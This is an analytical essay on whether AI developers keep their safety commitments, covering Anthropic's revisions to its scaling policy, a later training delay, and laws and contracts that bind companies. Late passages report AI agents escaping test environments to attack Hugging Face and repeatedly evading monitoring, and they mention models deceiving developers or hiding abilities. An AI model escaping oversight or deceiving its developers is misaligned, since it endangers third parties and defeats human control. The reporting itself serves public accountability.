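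Mowshowitz is probably right that a refusal that harms the company is better evidence than a promise to refuse. Anthropic has shown that it will accept a conflict with a government department over two uses of its models. But this is weaker evidence about whether it would give up its place in the race to build them, which could hurt it far more.

### Why the table gives no success rate

The percentage of promises kept depends on how the table is counted. If partly kept promises count as broken, and a row counts as kept when most of the companies in it did what they said, then companies kept four of the eight, or 50 percent. If each company in each row counts separately, they kept 22 of 52, or 42 percent. Fourteen of the failures are counted as failures only because the companies published no evidence of sharing information with governments. Without those, the figure is 22 of 38, or 58 percent.

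None of these figures is more correct than the others, and in all of them publishing a document counts the same as giving up a fifth of a company's computing power. Most of the 22 successes required little sacrifice, as publishing a document does. A company deciding whether to hold back a valuable model faces a larger sacrifice, and the table has only a handful of cases like that.

The sample is also skewed, and it is hard to say which way. Reporters have more reason to write about a broken promise than a kept one, so the known cases may overstate how often developers break their promises. But some broken promises never come to light. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, partly because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticized the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing its paperwork, but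 an employee who read it might well have kept quiet about other broken promises.

The four companies that reversed their bans on military work were responding to the same market and watching one another, so they provide much less evidence than four unrelated companies would. The same is true of the German manufacturers whose investment plans failed together in recessions.

Finally, the count leaves out any promise that a company withdraws before breaking it. Grok 4 exceeded a limit in xAI's draft framework, and xAI finished the framework a month after releasing the model. If xAI had finished it a month before the release, the draft limit would no longer have existed.

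## Why did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause, and who saw it coming?

Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before having to act on it. The pledge was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework the company first published in September 2023. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, before its models had reached the levels at which it expected the pledge to be hardest to keep. It had already revised the policy three times, and some of those revisions had made a pause less likely.

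### How the exceptions grew

In the first version, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the one before. If a model became able to help someone make a dangerous weapon, for example, Anthropic would need ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company promised to stop scaling (training more capable models with more computing power), or to hold back new models, if it became able to scale faster than it could comply with its safety procedures.

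Anthropic allowed itself one narrow exception based on rivals' conduct. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research group GovAI, that the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a case where AI could help prevent it. A competitor that was merely ahead and somewhat careless would not have fitted that description.

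In version 2, of October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception into a general escape clause. The company said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest in persuading the US government to regulate. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the most notable changes in version 2 but omits this one.

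Other revisions affected when Anthropic might have to pause. The company had originally treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own as a reason for stricter safeguards. It later decided that this ability, as first defined, did not call for ASL-3, so from version 2 onward the ability would prompt only more testing and faster preparation. In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. It also added thresholds in these versions, including one for models that speed up AI research and one for models that help state weapons programs.

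Version 2.2, of May 2025, narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly, skilled employees under the control of a foreign government. It now excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic argued that ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons, that these people would be more likely to get around the safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees would be able to steal it.

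The argument may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before meeting it, when it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place that same month.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains the pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as securing model weights against most government-backed thieves, are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

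Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and reserved the right to loosen them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from looser safeguards and says it will tighten them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals, which the company says are "not hard commitments". In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses how dangerous its models are and explains why it is going ahead with them. It must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers would need to judge its conclusions. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals create anyway, the company's board and the trust that helps govern it must approve the report.

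Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. An appendix to the policy describes three scenarios involving competitors:

| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic says it will do | Does it promise delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
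| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | No |

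"Highly capable" is a demanding standard because it means a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

Like the coffee contracts that follow the world price, the new promise depends on market conditions. In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay if the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. Companies are under the most pressure to cut corners in that situation, which the 2023 pledge covered except in an extreme emergency.

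Even the two promises of delay depend on what Anthropic believes about its rivals' unreleased models and private safeguards. The company acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, sees this part of the policy mainly as a signal of intentions.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times that spring. Version 3.1 added that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says it already had this freedom, which does not commit it to pausing. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 gave the trust more say over outside reviews and revised a threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but did not restore the pledge.

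### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gives in the policy is a collective action problem, in which one party's restraint achieves little unless others show it too. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models.

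This argument concerns the public interest rather than Anthropic's profits. It could be correct, but a company that was simply no longer willing to bear the cost of pausing would make the same argument.

Anthropic (2026) also said, when it announced the new policy, that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

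Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But the results were uncertain, which weakened its case, and American politics had meanwhile turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for later levels may also have been impossible for any single company to implement. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organization RAND describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

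Karnofsky adds that the old policy discouraged candor about risk. If staff could not tell whether a model had crossed a high threshold, they would have a reason to decide that it hadn't, because otherwise the company might have to stop work. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he felt considerable pressure to conclude that its models were not capable enough to trigger the requirements.

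Two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold in the old policy called AI R&D-4, which concerned models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. In version 3.0 it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

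Karnofsky is right that conditional commitments have a weakness. When the company that makes the promise also judges whether the condition is met, it can avoid having to act by misjudging the condition, perhaps without noticing. Anthropic's remedy was to make it easier to admit that the condition was met, by removing most of the consequences. It could instead have let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

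Anthropic's later conduct gives the argument some support. In November 2026, METR agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Five days later, the company told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold for AI research doubling the pace of progress. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on current models.

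Under the old policy, a finding that a model had reached a threshold this high could have obliged Anthropic to pause, so staff would have had a strong reason to avoid reaching that finding. But a company that is selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such a finding, and METR's review may have made it awkward to withhold.

Karnofsky also thinks companies work harder toward goals they can reach. Anthropic has reached some of its new ones. By April 2026 it had launched its planned security research projects and finished a report on its data policies. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it completed a system for finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months before the target date. In February it had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it could. Anthropic left itself enough time, unlike the students who handed in their theses late.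 But none of these goals required it to hold back a model, so they are weak evidence of how it would behave if one did.

### The case against Anthropic

Oliver Habryka, one of the critics, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agrees that Anthropic should have abandoned it. He objects, as Mowshowitz quotes him, that the company benefited from a promise and should answer for breaking it.

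Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He thinks these assurances made it socially acceptable for them to work at a company that was racing to build powerful AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that Anthropic also used the commitments to dismiss its opponents, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to regulate.

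Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, although he thanks the company for announcing the change in advance instead of on the day of a risky release. He also thinks the new policy is looser than the old escape clause. Version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without protection. As he reads version 3.0, the company is willing to cross thresholds first. He would like Anthropic to stop calling its plans commitments and to say that it is "intending" to carry them out.

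As its defenders point out, Anthropic never gave up the right to revise the policy, and the clause reserving that right was public. But a company that can change a promise at any time while encouraging people to treat it as binding gets much of the benefit of a commitment without being committed. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, largely concedes this. He told critics that the company's early wording and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more "ironclad" than they were, and he included himself among those who had shown poor judgment.

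Williams and Freund had mixed views of the new policy. They disliked it at first, mainly because dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Openly breaking the pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, but a report explaining why the company is going ahead with a dangerous model probably won't. They also fear that other developers will loosen their own commitments without publishing similar reports.

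On reflection they became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option because the escape clause would have rewarded the company for arguing that its contribution to the risk was small, even if it wasn't. But they would have liked Anthropic to add some promises that are easy to keep and don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for the release of very capable models.

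Their list leaves out the option of keeping a smaller version of the pledge, such as a pause of fixed length that would give governments and rivals time to respond. That would have set Anthropic back less than an open-ended pause and been easier for outsiders to check than a promise that depends on rivals' private safeguards. Karnofsky would probably object that it is hard to say in advance when even a short pause would do any good. He thinks a pause announced before the danger is obvious to others could make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money.

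Anthropic faced renewed criticism in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement declaring that the company was not a safe AI developer. The statement appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports more than 1,000 signatories, including winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, and says the statement concerns the severe risks of Anthropic's AI development. People could sign it for many reasons, so the number of signatures shows how much opposition the company faces, but not how many people object to the new policy.

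### New circumstances, misjudgment or insincerity?

Anthropic's announcement suggests that circumstances changed, because government action on AI safety came more slowly than the company had hoped. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, similarly said, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point." But Karnofsky thinks the poor prospects for strong regulation were already well known by February 2026, and that the rewrite mainly corrected design flaws.

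The change is also hard to blame on any particular rival. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes a world in which one developer pauses and the rest race ahead, then says that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic changed the policy in anticipation of that situation rather than invoking its escape clause, which would have required it to acknowledge the danger from its own models and press the government to act. Version 3.0 has a similar duty to report efforts to press the government, but it applies only if Anthropic both judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies on comparisons with rivals.

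The emergency exception in Anthropic's first policy shows that the company had also anticipated competition from reckless rivals. It set the bar for relaxing its rules extremely high, lowered the bar a year later, and gave up the general pledge sixteen months after that. It seems that Anthropic expected to accept a large sacrifice but became less willing as the sacrifice got closer.

There is some evidence of insincerity, but it is weaker. Thomas says he had thought for some time that a unilateral pause was relatively unlikely, and had been fairly open about it. He also says Anthropic had no secret version of the policy that spelled out how firm its commitments were. But discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff as early as January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it. Drafts circulated more widely for at least three months before the release.

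Thomas says there was no single moment when Anthropic decided the old commitments were not firm, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the changes only "very recently". The company could still have kept the pledge that year. But an engineer who joined in the summer of 2025 because of the pledge could not have known that her new colleagues were already discussing a policy without it.

Misjudgment probably explains most of what happened. Anthropic seems to have expected that it would find clear thresholds, that governments would respond to them, and that it would be willing to stop if they didn't. If so, poor planning was part of the failure. Anthropic promised safeguards for later levels before working out what those safeguards were, much as OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power without saying how to count it.

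### A forecast from inside the company

One Anthropic researcher had put his expectations on record. In an online discussion in 2023, Evan Hubinger told a critic who thought the policy unclear that its conditions for pausing were "very clear". He pointed to the security requirements, which he said could trigger a pause on their own, and to a commitment to work out what would halt scaling after ASL-3 by the time the company reached that level. (This seems to be the commitment that Anthropic dropped in version 2.1, shortly before it activated ASL-3.)

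Hubinger saw a reasonable chance that the security requirements would force a pause, although he didn't know whether Anthropic would announce one. He suggested a prediction market, where the price of a bet on an event serves as an estimate of its probability. Habryka created one, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them...*, about whether Anthropic would pause scaling for at least a month. Archived copies show a price of 21 percent in February 2025 and 11 percent in October 2025. By April 2026, Mowshowitz put it at about zero.

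Only 29 people had traded, and they used play money, so the price is a rough guide to informed opinion at best. Habryka and Hubinger were to settle the bet by agreement. If they couldn't agree, other people named on a list, including Karnofsky, would decide. Habryka also said that the answer would be "No" if Anthropic changed its security commitments without making them strictly stronger.

The absence of a pause does not mean that Anthropic broke its word. The policy required a pause only if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, and the purpose of the threat was to get them ready in time. Let L be the chance that the safeguards are late, and K the chance that, if they are, Anthropic keeps the commitment instead of rewriting or ignoring it. Then

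chance of a pause = L × K.

A price of 21 percent fits a company with a 25 percent chance of being late and an 84 percent chance of then keeping its word (0.25 × 0.84 = 0.21). It fits equally well a company with a 70 percent chance of being late and a 30 percent chance of then keeping its word. Someone who bet against a pause could therefore have trusted Anthropic's engineers or distrusted its leaders.

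The fall in the price is just as ambiguous. Between the two archived copies, Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place, and it later described their cost as reasonable. That alone should have lowered L. The policy arguably worked as intended for this level, with the threat of a pause making an actual pause unnecessary. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the RSP.

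But whether the safeguards were ready depends on what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky says that employees disagreed about the goal of ASL-3 security. Some thought that even skilled colleagues with authorized access should be unable to steal a model's weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. If those employees read the 2023 policy correctly, Anthropic should have paused in 2025, and it avoided pausing by narrowing the standard. On the looser reading, Anthropic met the standard without much trouble.

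Hubinger gave a pause a reasonable chance, so the absence of one does not by itself discredit his forecast. He has since said that he was describing the policy's limits, not promising that Anthropic would never change them. According to Mowshowitz, he also now thinks people should put less weight on the theory behind such policies. His larger mistake was his confidence in the policy's text. He carefully explained what would trigger a pause under that text, but Anthropic later changed it.

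Some outsiders had expected Anthropic not to keep its commitment to pause. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, had called the policy empty. After the change, he said he could recall only one exception to a pattern in which AI companies renege on expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due." Williams and Freund also say they had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. These recollections are less informative than the market, because people who expected Anthropic to keep the pledge have less reason to bring it up now. Yudkowsky's pattern is also too simple, since Anthropic did pay for its ASL-3 safeguards.

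Within Anthropic, Hubinger saw a reasonable chance of a pause, while Thomas thought one was relatively unlikely. Karnofsky, who joined full-time in 2025, had never seen a unilateral pause as a main purpose of such policies. An outsider who asked only one of them would have been misled about what the company as a whole expected to do.

### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human intentions and values. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

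Anthropic had also stopped the general release of some new models for a separate reason. Amodei said the company's filters for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

The training delay resembles the pause that Hubinger had thought possible, one that lasts more than a month and is partly about security. But the old commitments cannot have caused it, because Anthropic had already withdrawn them. The company may have been responding to its critics, to incidents that summer in which several developers' models broke out of their test environments, or to its own assessment of the risk. Karnofsky had said, correctly, that dropping the pledge would not rule out a pause.

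It is less clear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. The company was moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, and it had already moved dozens. That is a real sacrifice for a company in a race. Yet its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that six weeks would do little harm, or that a reputation for caution was worth more than the lost time.

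Amodei (2026) still opposes a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This is another prediction about the company's own conduct, and it is vaguer than the 2023 pledge because it depends on a change in its leaders' beliefs.

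He also wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. As in version 3.0, the company recommends more for the industry than it will do alone.

In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks probably would not qualify. Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) still called the company's safety standard "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but only the company will decide whether it is satisfied.

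## When do contracts and laws hold a company to its word?

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause without anyone's permission because no outsider had a right to enforce it. Contracts and laws can create that right. They also supply the penalty, P in the earlier formula, which can give a company a reason to keep its word even when it no longer gains much from being trusted. But someone has to be able to prove a breach, and a company that is allowed to rewrite its promise can avoid a breach by rewriting it first.

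### A factory and a headcount

In September 2009, the American food company Kraft said it was considering an offer for Cadbury, the British chocolate maker. Two years earlier, Cadbury had announced that it would close its Somerdale factory in southwestern England and move production to Poland. Kraft said it believed it could keep the factory open and, according to MBT Magazine's *U.K. Criticizes Kraft On Cadbury*, repeated this several times over the following months. After buying Cadbury, Kraft announced that Somerdale would close. According to LSE's *Contributing to post-Cadbury rule changes for UK corporate takeovers*, this reversal came a week after a promise to keep the factory open.

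The Takeover Panel, which regulates takeovers in Britain, accepted that Kraft had held "an honest and genuine belief" that it could keep the Somerdale factory running. *Kraft rapped for Cadbury takeover* reports that the Panel also found Kraft should not have made the promise without knowing the full facts. In effect, the Panel treated the promise as a forecast and faulted Kraft for making it carelessly. It criticized Kraft publicly, a sanction it had last used in 2007. Kraft said it was pleased that the Panel had found it acted in good faith. The factory closed in 2011.

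A public reprimand is a minor penalty in a takeover worth £11.5 billion. Kraft also received it after the takeover, when it no longer needed anyone's goodwill to complete the deal.

A promise can also be too vague to constrain a company. When the drug company Pfizer tried to buy a British rival in 2014, it spoke of a "long term commitment to the U.K." and claimed that this was legally binding, according to Fortune (2016). Its chief executive then admitted to angry members of Parliament that he expected to cut jobs. Pfizer could do so and still keep its promise, since a company can remain committed to a country while employing fewer people there.

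From the start of 2015, new takeover rules let a bidder give a "post-offer undertaking", a promise about what it will do after the takeover. These undertakings are voluntary but binding (Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs, 2016). The bidder must send the Takeover Panel written reports on its compliance, and the Panel can require it to appoint an independent supervisor. The Panel can also ask a court to order the bidder to do what it promised (Conventus Law, 2016).

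The Japanese investor SoftBank gave the first such undertakings in July 2016, when it offered £24 billion for the chip designer ARM. It promised to keep ARM's headquarters in Cambridge for five years, to at least double its British staff in that time, and to employ more people abroad. The companies then published a count of ARM's employees as of September 5, 2016, as the baseline. According to City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won "national interest" backing from Theresa May*, the promise meant at least 3,498 British employees by the autumn of 2021. SoftBank also had to keep the share of technical staff at 76.7 percent, or about 2,683 people, so it could not meet its commitments by hiring only non-technical staff.

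SoftBank's undertaking left much less open to argument than Pfizer's "long term commitment," and anyone with the payroll could check it. But a doubled headcount would not prove that the undertaking had changed SoftBank's behavior, because a buyer that plans to expand a chip designer would hire engineers anyway. Such a promise is tested only in a year when the buyer would rather cut staff.

Binding rules probably would not have saved Somerdale. A careful bidder would first have found out how far the move to Poland had gone, and might then have said nothing about the factory. Silence would still have been better, because it would not have given the workers false hope. Under binding rules, if a bidder talks warmly about jobs but won't give an undertaking, people also have reason to doubt that it will protect those jobs.

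The law firm HSF Kramer (2017), which advised the Panel on the SoftBank undertakings, expected bidders to use such undertakings rarely. It described the rules as suited to "specific, objective commitments", but many of the promises people most want from a company are neither specific nor objective.

### A fine, an order or a change of control

A company may decide to break a promise and pay the fine if it gains more than the fine by doing so. Paying its way out of a court order is harder, because a company that ignores one faces a dispute with the court as well as with the person it let down.

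Lenders often use a different method, which takes effect before serious harm is done. A bank might lend to a company on the condition, called a covenant, that the company's total debt stays below three times its yearly earnings. If the debt rises to 3.2 times earnings, the bank can demand its money back at once, even though the company has not missed a payment. Few borrowers can repay a large loan that quickly, so the company has to negotiate, and the bank gains a say in what the company does next.

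The covenant is tied to a number in the company's accounts, and the bank has reason to check it because its own money is at stake. The bank can also waive a breach if the company is basically sound, which makes the arrangement less rigid than a rule that must be either enforced or ignored. Schelling's worry about the house buyer's bet applies here too, since a lender can be persuaded not to enforce its rights, though it will usually want something in return.

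Like a loan covenant, a safety framework sets a threshold that is supposed to trigger action before any disaster. But safety frameworks have lacked an outside party that can enforce the threshold, as a bank does with a covenant.

### A company's own framework as a legal duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general enforces the law. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, when it applies safeguards, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The act does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be, so a company with a cautious framework takes on heavier legal duties than a company with a lax one.

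*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the drafters' reasoning. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. California lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and gives government bodies the means to check the companies' claims. This is partly to help lawmakers learn enough to write better laws later.

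The fines are small. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Even a hundred maximum fines would total less than four days' revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

The act may do more by making broken promises easier to discover than through its fines. In the earlier example of a company with no rivals, the gain needed to make it break its promise was $90 million if outsiders discovered every breach, but $22.5 million if they discovered only a quarter. The $67.5 million difference is far more than the maximum fine.

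SB 53 helps the state detect broken promises. Developers may not punish certain employees for reporting the company's violations of the act to the attorney general, or use contracts to prevent such reports. OpenAI's old exit agreements, which let it take back the equity of departing staff who criticized it, show why this protection matters. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But these summaries are confidential, and employees' reports and companies' reports of serious incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. Customers, investors and job applicants may therefore not learn of a broken promise that the state knows about.

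Williams and Freund note that the companies' frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, which has a code of practice spelling out its requirements. They think Anthropic's new Risk Reports contain broadly the information that companies are already expected to provide under the European code and SB 53, though under SB 53 it goes to officials rather than the public. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the state laws in California, New York and Illinois all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

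### May a company rewrite its framework first?

In California, a company may change its framework without anyone's approval, and the act does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

So a developer that expects to miss one of its own requirements can lawfully remove the requirement. The act makes this harder to do quietly, because it now requires an explanation for each material change. Zhu found none for any of the four revisions to xAI's framework. But a company can write a justification for nearly anything, and the 30 days seem to let it act under the new terms before the public sees them.

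A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the enforceable document. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which people argue about, may therefore not be the document that legally binds Anthropic. A company has decent reasons to keep two documents, since lawyers will press it to cut any aspiration that a court could hold it to. But readers can easily mistake a promise in one document for a duty in the other.

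The act can still apply to a promise made outside the legal framework. Frontier developers may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, wherever the statement appears, unless it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. On the Panel's findings, Kraft would not have qualified for this exception, because it was honest but had no reasonable basis for what it said. In a similar case against an AI developer, a court might ask whether anyone had worked out how the company would pause before it said that it would. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a sincere prediction as a false statement at all.

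### The first alleged breaches

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It concerned OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that reached the "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The group said that the framework required safeguards at that threshold against the model acting deceptively or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

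OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which OpenAI read as requiring the extra safeguards for fewer models. But Fortune (2026) reports that the company also conceded the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report that accompanied the model.

OpenAI may well have intended that reading from the start, but it published the clarification alongside the model to which the requirement might have applied. If a bank wrote a vague loan covenant, it would argue with the borrower over what the covenant meant, and a court might have to decide. Here, OpenAI wrote the text it must obey and was the first to interpret it, so an ambiguity favors the developer unless the attorney general is willing to litigate.

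A more serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), a Mission Local article, reported that the incident fell outside SB 53. The act's definitions suggest why. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which generally involves death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. It can also involve a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. A cyberattack that hurts nobody can fail to meet any of these criteria.

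OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). After an embarrassing failure, a company may find strict rules attractive if they also bind its rivals.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued in November, without waiting for an amendment. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which both apply to all kinds of businesses.

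Bonta alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested its models in secure, constantly monitored environments, even though it had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

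If Bonta wins, a general law will have proved more useful than the one written for the purpose. He is asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and OpenAI could not avoid that order by revising its framework. He also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies, which suggests that a safety policy can become evidence against a company whether or not a statute makes it binding.

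This approach is harder to apply to promises about future choices. The alleged deception concerns what OpenAI was doing at the time, such as whether it was watching its agents, and a court can establish that from records. But if a company says "We will pause if our safeguards are not ready", then changes its mind, announces the change and carries on, it has not obviously deceived anyone. Companies may also respond to lawsuits of this kind by saying less, as the Reserve Bank of Australia did after it was criticized.

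### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Bonta already had separate authority over OpenAI because the company began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the people they are meant to benefit. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. After Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, pressed the company, it drew up a plan that left the charity in control. In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object, subject to conditions.

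The condition closest to a promise to pause is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which lets a safety committee of the charity's board halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On questions of safety and security, directors of the business may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' profits. However, nothing in the memorandum obliges the committee to order a pause in any particular circumstances.

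OpenAI cannot end the memorandum on its own, the way Anthropic withdrew its pledge, because both sides must consent in writing. A San Francisco court settles disputes. OpenAI must make senior executives available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter and give the staff timely information about its operations. It must also give 21 days' notice before the charity agrees to certain major changes, such as a sale of control or a new mission for the business. The attorney general can hire experts to study those changes at the charity's expense.

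Some of the terms are weaker than others, though. OpenAI may reduce the safety committee's authority as long as it tells the attorney general in advance. Notice gives the state time to go to court, but not the power to veto the change. OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' other duties, which the directors could cite if they ever wanted to leave.

In its Charter, an older statement of principles, OpenAI promised more than a pause. It said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and would help that rival instead. The memorandum requires the business to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the business will use. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the original plan, welcomes this but argues that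 the promise would legally bind the business only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the document that legally establishes a company. The certificate does not include it. The coalition also notes that a September 2024 document that the public can't read apparently sets out the committee's powers.

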